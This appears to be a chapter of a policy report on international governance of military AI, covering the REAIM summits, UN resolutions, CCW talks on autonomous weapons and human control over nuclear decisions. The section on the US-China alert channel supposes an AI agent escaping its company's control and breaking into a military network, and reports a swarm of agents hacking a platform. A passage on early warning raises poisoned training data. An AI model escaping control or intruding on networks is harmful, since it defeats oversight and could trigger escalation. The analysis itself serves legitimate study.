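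China's reasons for not signing the A Coruña text are less clear. Its objection in Seoul concerned nuclear weapons, which the A Coruña text does not mention. According to a Chinese foreign ministry readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of China's delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control. He also called on countries to give up the pursuit of absolute military advantage and to support the UN in developing rules based on broad consensus. Little of this conflicts with the substance of the text, but Li's emphasis on the UN suggests that China objects partly to who writes the rules.

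A *Beijing Daily* reporter, Jin Liang, gives a fuller account, though it is a journalist's reading and not an official position. Jin argues that terms such as "responsible use" are vague, that the text does nothing to offset the lead of the countries that developed the technology first, and that China wants room to catch up. He adds that nobody could verify compliance, so a state that kept its promises might be helping rivals that did not. He also finds the principles too general to address dangers such as battlefield misjudgement. Afina heard nearly the opposite complaint from other governments. If both are right, redrafting would not have solved the problem, because more detail might have satisfied critics who found the text empty but driven away others who found it demanding.

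Russia has not had the chance to endorse the summits' outcomes, because the organisers excluded it over its invasion of Ukraine. At UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, its delegation called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others. The exclusion weakens the summits' claim to speak for states in general and leaves out a country fighting a major war. But Russia might not have endorsed the outcomes even if invited, since it voted against the General Assembly's resolution, where it had the same rights as every other state.

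### Nairobi and the argument over more documents

When the third summit ended, nobody had announced a fourth, and some participants expected none. On 19 June 2026, at a conference of the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, Kenya announced that it would host one. TechArena (2026) gave the dates as 7 and 8 April 2027, but Capital FM (2026) reported in October that the summit would take place in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April. Kenya will be the first African country and the first from the Global South to host the summit, as The Standard notes.

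Kenya hosted the African regional consultations for REAIM in 2024 and 2025 and endorsed Pathways to Action. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan technology envoy who chaired the preparations, wants the summit to move from broad commitments to implementation, including national capabilities and the readiness of institutions. The organisers of the A Coruña summit had much the same aim and wrote another document to pursue it.

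RSIS doubts that a fourth outcome document would help and argues that a future summit may need to focus on concrete ways to put safeguards in place. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, adds that Kenya will have to help show what the series offers that other multilateral forums do not. The disarmament research institute UNIDIR (2026) says REAIM is at a turning point and calls for it to fit with the growing work at the UN.

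Others see a role for the summits that does not depend on signatures. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the process and keep inviting China and the United States, but worry less about how much either takes part. The summits could also provide some of the training and capacity-building expected from the American declaration. Just Security suggests a year-round dialogue between governments, companies and researchers, free of UN formality, which could start by giving countries of the Global South better access to technology developers. In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for companies that supply military AI. They are developing it with contributors from firms including Microsoft, which would be difficult in a negotiation open only to states.

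There is still a case for negotiating summit texts. The three documents give officials a common vocabulary, and a ministry that wants money for testing can cite a commitment its government has already made. Without an outcome document, ministers also have less reason to attend a summit, and their governments have no deadline for settling a position. But the drafters of a fourth text would probably face the same choice as those of the last one. More detail would reduce the number of endorsements, and a return to general principles would add little to what more than 60 states accepted in The Hague and Seoul.

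Kenya could avoid that choice by asking the 45 endorsers of Pathways to Action to report on what they have done. The text includes no reporting schedule and no body to collect the answers. A short questionnaire would be enough at first, covering, for example, whether each state has named a responsible official or has a procedure for recording incidents. States could leave out anything secret, and those that did not endorse the text could answer too. Even limited replies would help the delegates in Nairobi see which recommendations armed forces can carry out and which they have ignored.

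## What has the United Nations done about military AI?

The United Nations opens its talks on military AI to all member states, unlike the summits on the subject. It has worked on two tracks. In the General Assembly, large majorities have voted three years running to study and discuss AI in the military domain as a whole. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument. Neither track has yet produced a new binding rule for armies.

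### Resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which lead the summits, proposed the first resolution in 2024. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, according to a UN press release. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239.

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. Read literally, this is almost circular, but it does rule out the argument that AI is too new for existing law to cover. The reference to the life cycle extends this to design and purchase, so a ministry could not ignore the law until its officers first used a targeting program. But states did not have to agree on what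 the law requires at any of those stages, which is what they dispute.

The resolution also lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of the technology to non-state groups. Most of these could arise from software that never controls a weapon. The resolution encourages states to address them from several perspectives, including law and ethics, but leaves each state to decide how.

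The Assembly also asked the secretary-general for a report, which he published in June 2025. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the report covers opportunities and challenges, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps. It drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. More than five times as many states had voted for the resolution in committee. Writing a national position takes much more work than voting for a study, because the foreign and defence ministries first have to agree on it, and small governments may have lacked the staff.

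The sponsors returned to the committee in November 2025. According to a UN transcript, the Dutch delegation said they had consulted other governments individually, in small groups and in open meetings. That partly answers the complaint that a few countries write the rules for everyone else. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the committee approved the new text by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58, with 167 votes in favour. The five opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which had supported the resolution a year earlier.

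The resolution that the United States and Russia opposed was modest. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it, along with a Mexican resolution on nuclear command, as an effort to understand the consequences of military AI. Its main practical result was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for states to discuss the secretary-general's report. The disarmament office would then send the First Committee a "written factual summary". Because states did not have to negotiate this summary, none of them could block it, but it also did not commit them to anything.

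### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. Governments, researchers, companies and campaigners took part, but the United States did not attend.

Experts described how armed forces already use AI. Their examples included the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets during the air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026, and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants worried that if software shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, people have less time to check that the target is the right one and to notice software mistakes. They thought this could lead to unnecessary civilian deaths and unintended escalation. The concern applies to software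 that advises as well as to weapons that attack on their own, so it goes beyond what the CCW can discuss.

The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would mean giving up Maven, to exchanges of information, which could leave every existing system in place. Another was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. States did not reach consensus on any of these, and Klare reports that Russia adamantly opposed binding measures. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, suggested that governments spend the following months working out what the General Assembly could do next.

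Much of the meeting was about procedure. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many saw an open-ended working group, which any member state can join, as the obvious choice. Several states said that to be effective, such a group would need to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

### The structured dialogue

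The First Committee took up the subject again in October 2026. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, both insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets, and warned that AI could make existing problems worse without human control. The United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. The Trump administration uses that word for AI in general, so the objection also covered existing AI.

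On 30 October the committee approved the draft of a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, the most so far. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. The phrase suggests something more organised than the June exchanges but looser than a working group mandated to produce recommendations. The committee's vote is a recommendation, and the draft becomes a resolution only when the full Assembly adopts it.

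The sponsors had reason to be cautious, because the committee votes in October and the CCW's review conference was not due to settle the future of the talks on autonomous weapons until mid-November. Just Security had written in advance that creating a new process in October might not help the CCW talks, but that states would lose time and momentum if they waited, because the committee's next session was a year away.

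On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva, a more permanent venue for research, dialogue and training. It held a forum on military AI in October. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) links the initiative to "dire concerns" about the threat AI could pose to humanity.

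A research institute such as UNIDIR can invite companies and speak frankly about technical problems, and it keeps its expertise when diplomats move to other posts, but it cannot adopt a position on behalf of states. It could still prepare the structured dialogue by working out examples for diplomats to discuss, such as what a commander would need to know before accepting a program's recommendation.

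### Autonomous weapons and the push to negotiate

The other track, the CCW's expert group, dates from 2016 and is narrower and further along. In September 2026 the group agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A News reports that the group also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal nature.

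Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from a South Korean news magazine, criticises the text because wording on human control and protection was dropped from it. Human control had been among the most widely supported ideas in the talks a year earlier, but under the consensus rule, wide support is not enough to keep wording in a text. States can propose the wording again during the next two years, but they will need the agreement of the same governments.

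On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates for international law and wants binding rules.

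The vote showed that few governments openly oppose negotiations, but it could not start them. Any state may attend the CCW's expert group, but only the convention's 128 parties can make decisions under it, so at least 35 of the 163 states that voted in favour had no say in whether negotiations would begin. Four of the five states that voted against, all except North Korea, were parties, and any one of them could have blocked negotiations under the consensus rule.

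Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee of the review conference, had already circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. Under it, states would have negotiated for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, and finished a draft protocol by the end. States last added a protocol to the CCW in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. A group of seven countries from different regions wanted to go faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wanted a one-year deadline. It said states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol as a waste of resources.

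Supporters also argued that the convention's reputation was at stake. Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. That could put pressure on governments that value the CCW, including the United States and Russia, because a frustrated majority might move the subject to a forum where they had no veto.

### The review conference

The review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, ended early on the 21st. The mandate it adopted keeps the two-year period Schialer proposed but drops his plan to negotiate a protocol. Instead, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".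 He said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can regulate rather than prohibit.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that the secretary-general had wanted states to agree on a binding instrument by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that she thinks such an instrument is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

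Campaigners were harsher. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) that states had put the problem off for two more years. Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay would harm civilians because the technology was already reaching battlefields.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" will probably affect the outcome more than the daily work. Diplomats will still propose wording, object to it and look for compromises, but a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled in advance that the result should be law. Under the current mandate, states can spend two years on the text and then find in 2028 that one of them will accept it only as voluntary guidance. Supporters of a treaty would then have to choose between a weak text with the major military powers and a stronger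 one without them.

Still, the group's task is now to produce an instrument, whereas until November it was to agree on elements of a possible one. The United States and Russia allowed this change even though both had voted three weeks earlier against the General Assembly's call for negotiations. They may have accepted it because it leaves their options open, but they will now have to comment on actual provisions.

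Procedural disagreements kept the conference from its more ordinary task of reviewing how states are implementing the convention. Nakamitsu found this especially unfortunate at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties. Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be part of a convention whose members cannot always agree to discuss compliance.

### What the United States, Russia and China want

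The three powers differ on whether the UN should deal with military AI at all, and on whether new rules should be binding.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/58 | Against | Against | In favour |
| Geneva exchanges, June 2026 | Absent | Attended, with a working paper | Attended |
| A new UN process on military AI | Opposes | Would accept one that works by consensus and includes the major powers | Supports |
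| An instrument on autonomous weapons | Prefers voluntary guidelines | Prefers voluntary guidelines | Publicly supports a binding one |

The American government objects above all to the UN's role. When it voted against resolution 80/58, it argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. In the Security Council in September 2026, its representative again opposed global management of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews. President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. On this view, each government should answer for its own armed forces, and common rules would mainly hold back the leading country.

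The United States has acted on this view even in a forum where it could block any recommendation. In 2026 it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states and makes recommendations by consensus. Just Security reports that the commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. The United States still takes part in the CCW, however. It may be more willing to discuss a defined class of weapons than to let a UN forum consider everything its armed forces do with AI.

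Russia has voted against the resolutions on military AI since the first one. Its UN ambassador has said that he sees no reason for further restrictions on the technology, according to the Russian outlet 72news. But in Geneva Russia did not oppose a dialogue as such. Its conditions were consensus, inclusivity and the participation of all the major powers. It proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue and thought the commission could agree on practical guiding principles. Just Security suggests that the proposal may have been partly mischievous, since Russia knew that the United States had just kept the commission from meeting formally.

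Russia does support binding rules on cyber security. In the First Committee's debate on the subject in October 2026, it submitted a draft favouring a legally binding treaty based on national sovereignty. France and Ukraine criticised the draft, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control or paralyse an existing UN cyber security process. Russia replied that its wording was neutral. It seems to prefer binding law where it can shape the content and voluntary principles where a treaty might limit weapons it is using in Ukraine, although it does not describe its position that way.

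China is the most supportive of the three. It wants a UN process and calls for limits on AI and close cooperation on security. In Geneva, it accused the United States of supervising its AI companies too weakly. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said certain major powers were trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

China also ties rules on military AI to access to technology. In early December 2026 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology for the fourth time. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the occasion to condemn the abuse of export controls and a technological "iron curtain", according to the Chinese outlet Yicai. Many developing countries share that grievance, but linking the two issues makes an agreement with the United States harder, because Washington would have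 to discuss its technology controls as well as its weapons.

Supporting a binding instrument on autonomous weapons also carries little risk for China at present, because Russia and the United States make one unlikely. Just Security expects China, as a major military power with advanced AI, to be cautious about anything that would limit its current advantages. The next two years will test China's support, because the expert group has to write provisions that would also apply to Chinese drones.

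The three are also permanent members of the Security Council, the UN body that can adopt decisions binding on every member state. But each has a veto, so the Council can bind them only if they agree. The Council debated AI in September 2025 and again in September 2026, and these debates have been more useful for learning the three countries' positions than for changing them.

### One working group or several processes?

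One argument for a single UN working group is that governments already discuss military uses of AI in the CCW, the General Assembly and the REAIM summits, and may soon do so in the structured dialogue. A small foreign ministry with two disarmament diplomats cannot contribute much to meetings in Geneva, New York and Nairobi. Just Security warns that the current arrangement scatters effort and loses momentum, and argues that a working group could serve as a central forum. Unlike the summits, it would be open to Russia. American absence would weaken its claim to be universal, but the United States could join later.

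The case against a new working group is that it might add to the problem. The UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and states of every size struggle to take part in all of them. Overlap also lets governments avoid a question. If a state dislikes a drone proposal made in the working group, it can say that the proposal belongs in the CCW and then block it there. The dispute over Russia's cyber draft is a further warning, because Russia took its proposal elsewhere even though the UN already had a single mechanism for that subject.

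The November decision makes the overlap easier to manage. The CCW's experts will work on autonomous weapons until 2028, so a General Assembly group could leave those weapons to them and deal with everything else, including software that supports commanders, planning tools, and the ways AI might speed up a crisis. No UN body has a standing mandate for these uses, and the autonomous weapons talks can do least about them. The boundary would be imperfect because the same program can advise an officer and direct a weapon, but a few disputes over it would do less harm than two groups negotiating the same text.

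This division might not last beyond 2028. Austria, which sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, has been waiting for the outcome of the CCW talks before deciding whether to propose a new process in the Assembly. If the CCW talks produce no instrument, or one that Austria and others consider too weak, supporters of a treaty may want to negotiate in a forum that decides by majority. They might be tempted to use the working group, but the larger argument over a ban could easily crowd out its narrower subjects.

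The sponsors would also have to choose the group's decision-making rule. Just Security suggests that requiring consensus could make Russia and the United States more willing to take part, since each could block an outcome it disliked. The evidence supports this for Russia, which asked for such a rule. The evidence is much weaker for the United States, which stayed away from the June exchanges even though there was nothing to adopt, and obstructed the Disarmament Commission even though it works by consensus. The sponsors would therefore be giving every member state a veto mainly to bring in Russia, which took part in the June exchanges without a consensus rule.

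Majority voting seems better than consensus for a group that only makes recommendations. A state that loses a vote takes on no obligation and can record its objections, and the rest can still publish advice on questions such as how to test decision-support software. The group could try for consensus first and vote only when that fails. Majority voting would suit binding rules less well, because they wouldn't have much effect unless the states with the most advanced military AI accepted them.

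## What have states agreed about AI in nuclear decisions?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people must keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. States have come closer to an explicit norm on this than on any other strategic use of AI. Yet none of the nine voted for the General Assembly's resolution on the subject in December 2025. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and repeated their promises of human control when they explained their votes. These promises are firmest about the order to launch, but AI is more likely to influence what happens before that order.

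### Where AI could enter

States could use AI at any stage of a nuclear weapons launch. Satellites and radars watch for an attack, and intelligence analysts try to work out what a rival intends. Planners prepare possible responses, advisers recommend one, and a leader decides. The order then goes to the crews who release the weapons.

Suppose that, in a crisis, one program reports that a rival has probably launched four missiles. Another detects signs in intercepted messages that the rival's leaders have moved to shelters. A third compares three ways to retaliate and ranks an immediate strike first, because the country could lose some of its own missiles by waiting. The president has a few minutes to choose. If the president orders the strike, a human has made the decision and the government has kept any promise that only people will launch nuclear weapons, even though software raised the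 alarm, supplied the apparent motive and drew up the options.

Armed forces have reasons to want AI at these earlier stages. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) suggests that more accurate information processing could improve early warning, reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. It also reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network of American, Chinese and Russian sources on AI in nuclear command. All three groups of sources describe uses in early warning and in support for commanders' decisions. The Russian sources also mention planning for retaliation, and describe AI as already in use for day-to-day decision support. What these sources describe may differ from what the countries' armed forces have installed.

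Software for the same stages is hard to test. An army can test tank-recognition software on real tanks, but no country has a record of real nuclear missile attacks to train or test software on. RSIS warns that a system that does well in simulations may therefore struggle in actual operations. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis. Fast output could also leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy, although a program that reliably dismissed false alarms would leave more.

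Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was entering early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance. He added that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

### The American, British and French promises

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements. In June 2022, the United Kingdom promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. Two months later, it joined France and the United States in a more detailed promise of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They made this promise in a paper for the review conference of the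 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly every state without nuclear weapons has agreed not to acquire them.

The word "informing" extends this promise beyond release to warning, intelligence and advice, but governments still have a lot of discretion. If an officer in the crisis above had read the missile alert before passing it on, that would have been a form of involvement. The three governments also did not define which actions are "critical".

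In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the commitment in its review of nuclear policy, this time promising to keep "a human 'in the loop'". The Pentagon had defined that phrase ten years earlier for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise each target. The definition suits weapons that cannot fire without human approval, but it is harder to apply to programs that give advice, because they can shape a president's view of a crisis without needing anyone's approval.

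The American commitment has survived a change of administration, which is some evidence of a norm. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording drops the reference to "all actions critical to" those decisions, so a reader could take it to require only one person somewhere in the process, though the change may just be looser drafting.

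### The Biden and Xi understanding

Paul Dean, a State Department official, had urged China and Russia to match the three Western promises. In remarks reported by The News International, he called human control of nuclear decisions "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour". China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

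This is the only joint statement on the subject by an American and a Chinese leader. It is narrower than the Western promise because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both governments could let software run every earlier stage without contradicting it. Biden left office two months later. China has since restated the general idea in a November 2025 white paper, which says that people must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

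Three other nuclear-armed states have made their own statements. Russia said in its report to the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports this principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

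### Seoul and A Coruña

The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit of September 2024 repeated the Western formula almost word for word, including "informing" decisions. Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint, including Pakistan. China did not, and according to Just Security it objected mainly to this formula. Two months later, China agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. It may have been willing to promise human control over a launch but not over everything that informs one. It may also have disliked adopting a formula that its rivals had written. We cannot tell from the two statements alone which of these reasons lay behind the objection.

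The A Coruña text of February 2026 dropped the sentence and does not mention nuclear weapons. If the drafters hoped the omission would attract China, it did not. The summit also missed a chance to have its endorsers repeat the Seoul commitment, which the United States was still making in its own documents three months later.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico led the effort to bring the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The general resolution on military AI received 49 more votes in favour than this one on the same day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: six nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, North Korea, Israel and France), plus Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.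 The other three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This covers the whole system, including the parts that only collect or transmit information. The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons, and to explain, as far as national security allows, how they put those policies into practice. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in the existing disarmament bodies.

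The sponsors evidently tried to make the text acceptable to the nuclear-armed states. The preamble quotes the statement by Biden and Xi and part of the French and British promise. In the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that much of the text's ambition on disarmament had been given up and that nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

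### Why three governments opposed a text that demanded human control

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which its delegate read on behalf of all three countries on 31 October, gives as one reason that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The delegate then repeated the 2022 promise.

The complaint has some basis. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification that a state has given up its weapons. The text lists malfunction, hallucination and intrusion as risks, but leaves out the possibility that AI could catch a false alarm or give a leader more time to decide. A government that hopes to improve its early warning with AI has reason to find the text one-sided.

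But other governments with much the same complaint did not vote against the text. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, though it thought the text could have covered more of the ways AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought the preamble mixed up general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The complaint about missing benefits therefore explains why the three governments did not support the text better than it explains why they voted against it rather than abstaining.

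RSIS suggests that the three states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The difference between the resolution and their own promise supports this. Each state can interpret and revise its promise as it likes. The resolution would have had them accept a broader demand, publish policies that satisfied it and return to the subject in UN forums. The United States had another reason, since it opposed UN work on military AI in general.

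Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Experts and young scholars from the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have an official dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not cover AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Russia's condition would therefore have postponed the Assembly's work indefinitely, unless Russia or another nuclear power started such talks.

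According to RSIS, Pakistan had a more substantive objection. It said the resolution overlooked dangers outside the command system, and that nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage their command systems and how much they disclose. A small arsenal may depend on secrecy to survive an attack, so publishing details about command could harm its owner more than it would harm the United States.

### The 2026 conferences

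The NPT review conference in April and May 2026 was the next chance to agree on wording. It could have mattered more than resolution 80/23 because the conference works by consensus, so a final document would have had the support of all five recognised nuclear powers.

A sentence on human control over nuclear command had wide support at first. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement among those who supported some version of it. Cambodia stressed that states cannot delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the sentence unnecessary, and the drafters removed it. According to InDepthNews, no other state had opposed the language in earlier drafts. South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* reports that the final draft said only that discussions on the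 risks of emerging technologies should continue.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip, but the evidence concerns only Russia. France and the United States had put the principle in their national reports to the conference. Russia had too, in its own words, which suggests that it objected to a collective text more than to the principle.

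The conference ended without a final document for the third time in a row, so keeping the sentence would not have produced an agreement. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this largely to another sentence, about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept.

Resolution 80/23 had also put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. In the First Committee on 19 October, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained on the resolution a year earlier, so its statement is another case of a nuclear-armed state accepting the principle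 in its own words. Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the Mexican initiative in early November. In La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026), he says it aims to keep AI from ever deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction, which also include chemical and biological arms.

On 4 December, the states that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference with a similar appeal to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) gives their number as 75 and reports that the nuclear powers did not attend. The appeal adds to the pressure on those powers, but the states making it have no nuclear weapons to apply it to.

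### The American and Chinese alert channel

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have agreed to communicate about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that he did not explain how it would work. Later that week, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for such incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

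Neither announcement restricts AI in nuclear command, but the channel could still help in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an AI agent escaped an American company's control and broke into a Chinese military network that also carries nuclear orders. Officials in Beijing might think the United States was preparing to attack. A quick message saying the intrusion was an accident would give them another explanation to consider. This example is hypothetical, but The Straits Times mentions a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

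Beijing would also have to believe the message, which is harder when the two governments accuse each other of bad faith over AI. Analysts also see a practical weakness in the absence of private companies from the arrangement. A company would probably learn of a runaway agent before its government did, so the channel would depend on how fast the company reported it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, considers the talks a success because they will continue, and thinks later meetings could take up the use of AI in weapons. The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions would be a natural place to start, since both governments have already accepted its wording.

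### What outsiders could check

| Text | Who accepted it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, August 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | 61 states, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States | The same |
| Biden and Xi statement, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
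| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | The whole command, control and communications system |

The nuclear-armed states have mostly accepted that a machine should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. They give up little by accepting this, since few leaders would want to hand over that decision. They have agreed on less about the stages at which AI is more useful, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the text that covers all of those stages.

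None of the four texts provides for inspection. Outsiders can check whether a government has published a policy and whether its wording has changed, as the American wording did between 2022 and 2026, but not whether a warning centre uses AI or how long an officer spends on an alert before passing it on.

A promise to follow a particular procedure would be easier to check. For example, a government could declare that its officers will not treat a warning from an AI system as confirmed until they have compared it with a source that does not use AI. Rivals would still have to take this largely on trust, but a parliamentary committee with access to classified information could ask to see the rule in the operators' manuals. Governments could reasonably refuse to describe their sensors, but disclosing such a rule would reveal little that an attacker could use.

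The five recognised nuclear powers can also compare such procedures, without negotiating a text, at the new AI centre at Geiss's institute in Geneva. Geiss said all five, including Russia and the United States, help fund the centre.

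## What happens to human judgement when software advises commanders?

Decision-support software leaves the final decision to a person, but it affects what that person knows, which options they consider and how long they have to think. Much of the recent evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month. On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The causes, including how far the software contributed, are still disputed.

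### From data to a strike

Suppose an air force wants to disable a rival's coastal missile units, and its software recommends bombing a particular warehouse. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), one such system, Maven, combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals in a single interface. An officer can check the date of a photograph of the warehouse if the interface shows it, but can't check information that never reached the system, such as a colleague's note in another database that the building is now a clinic.

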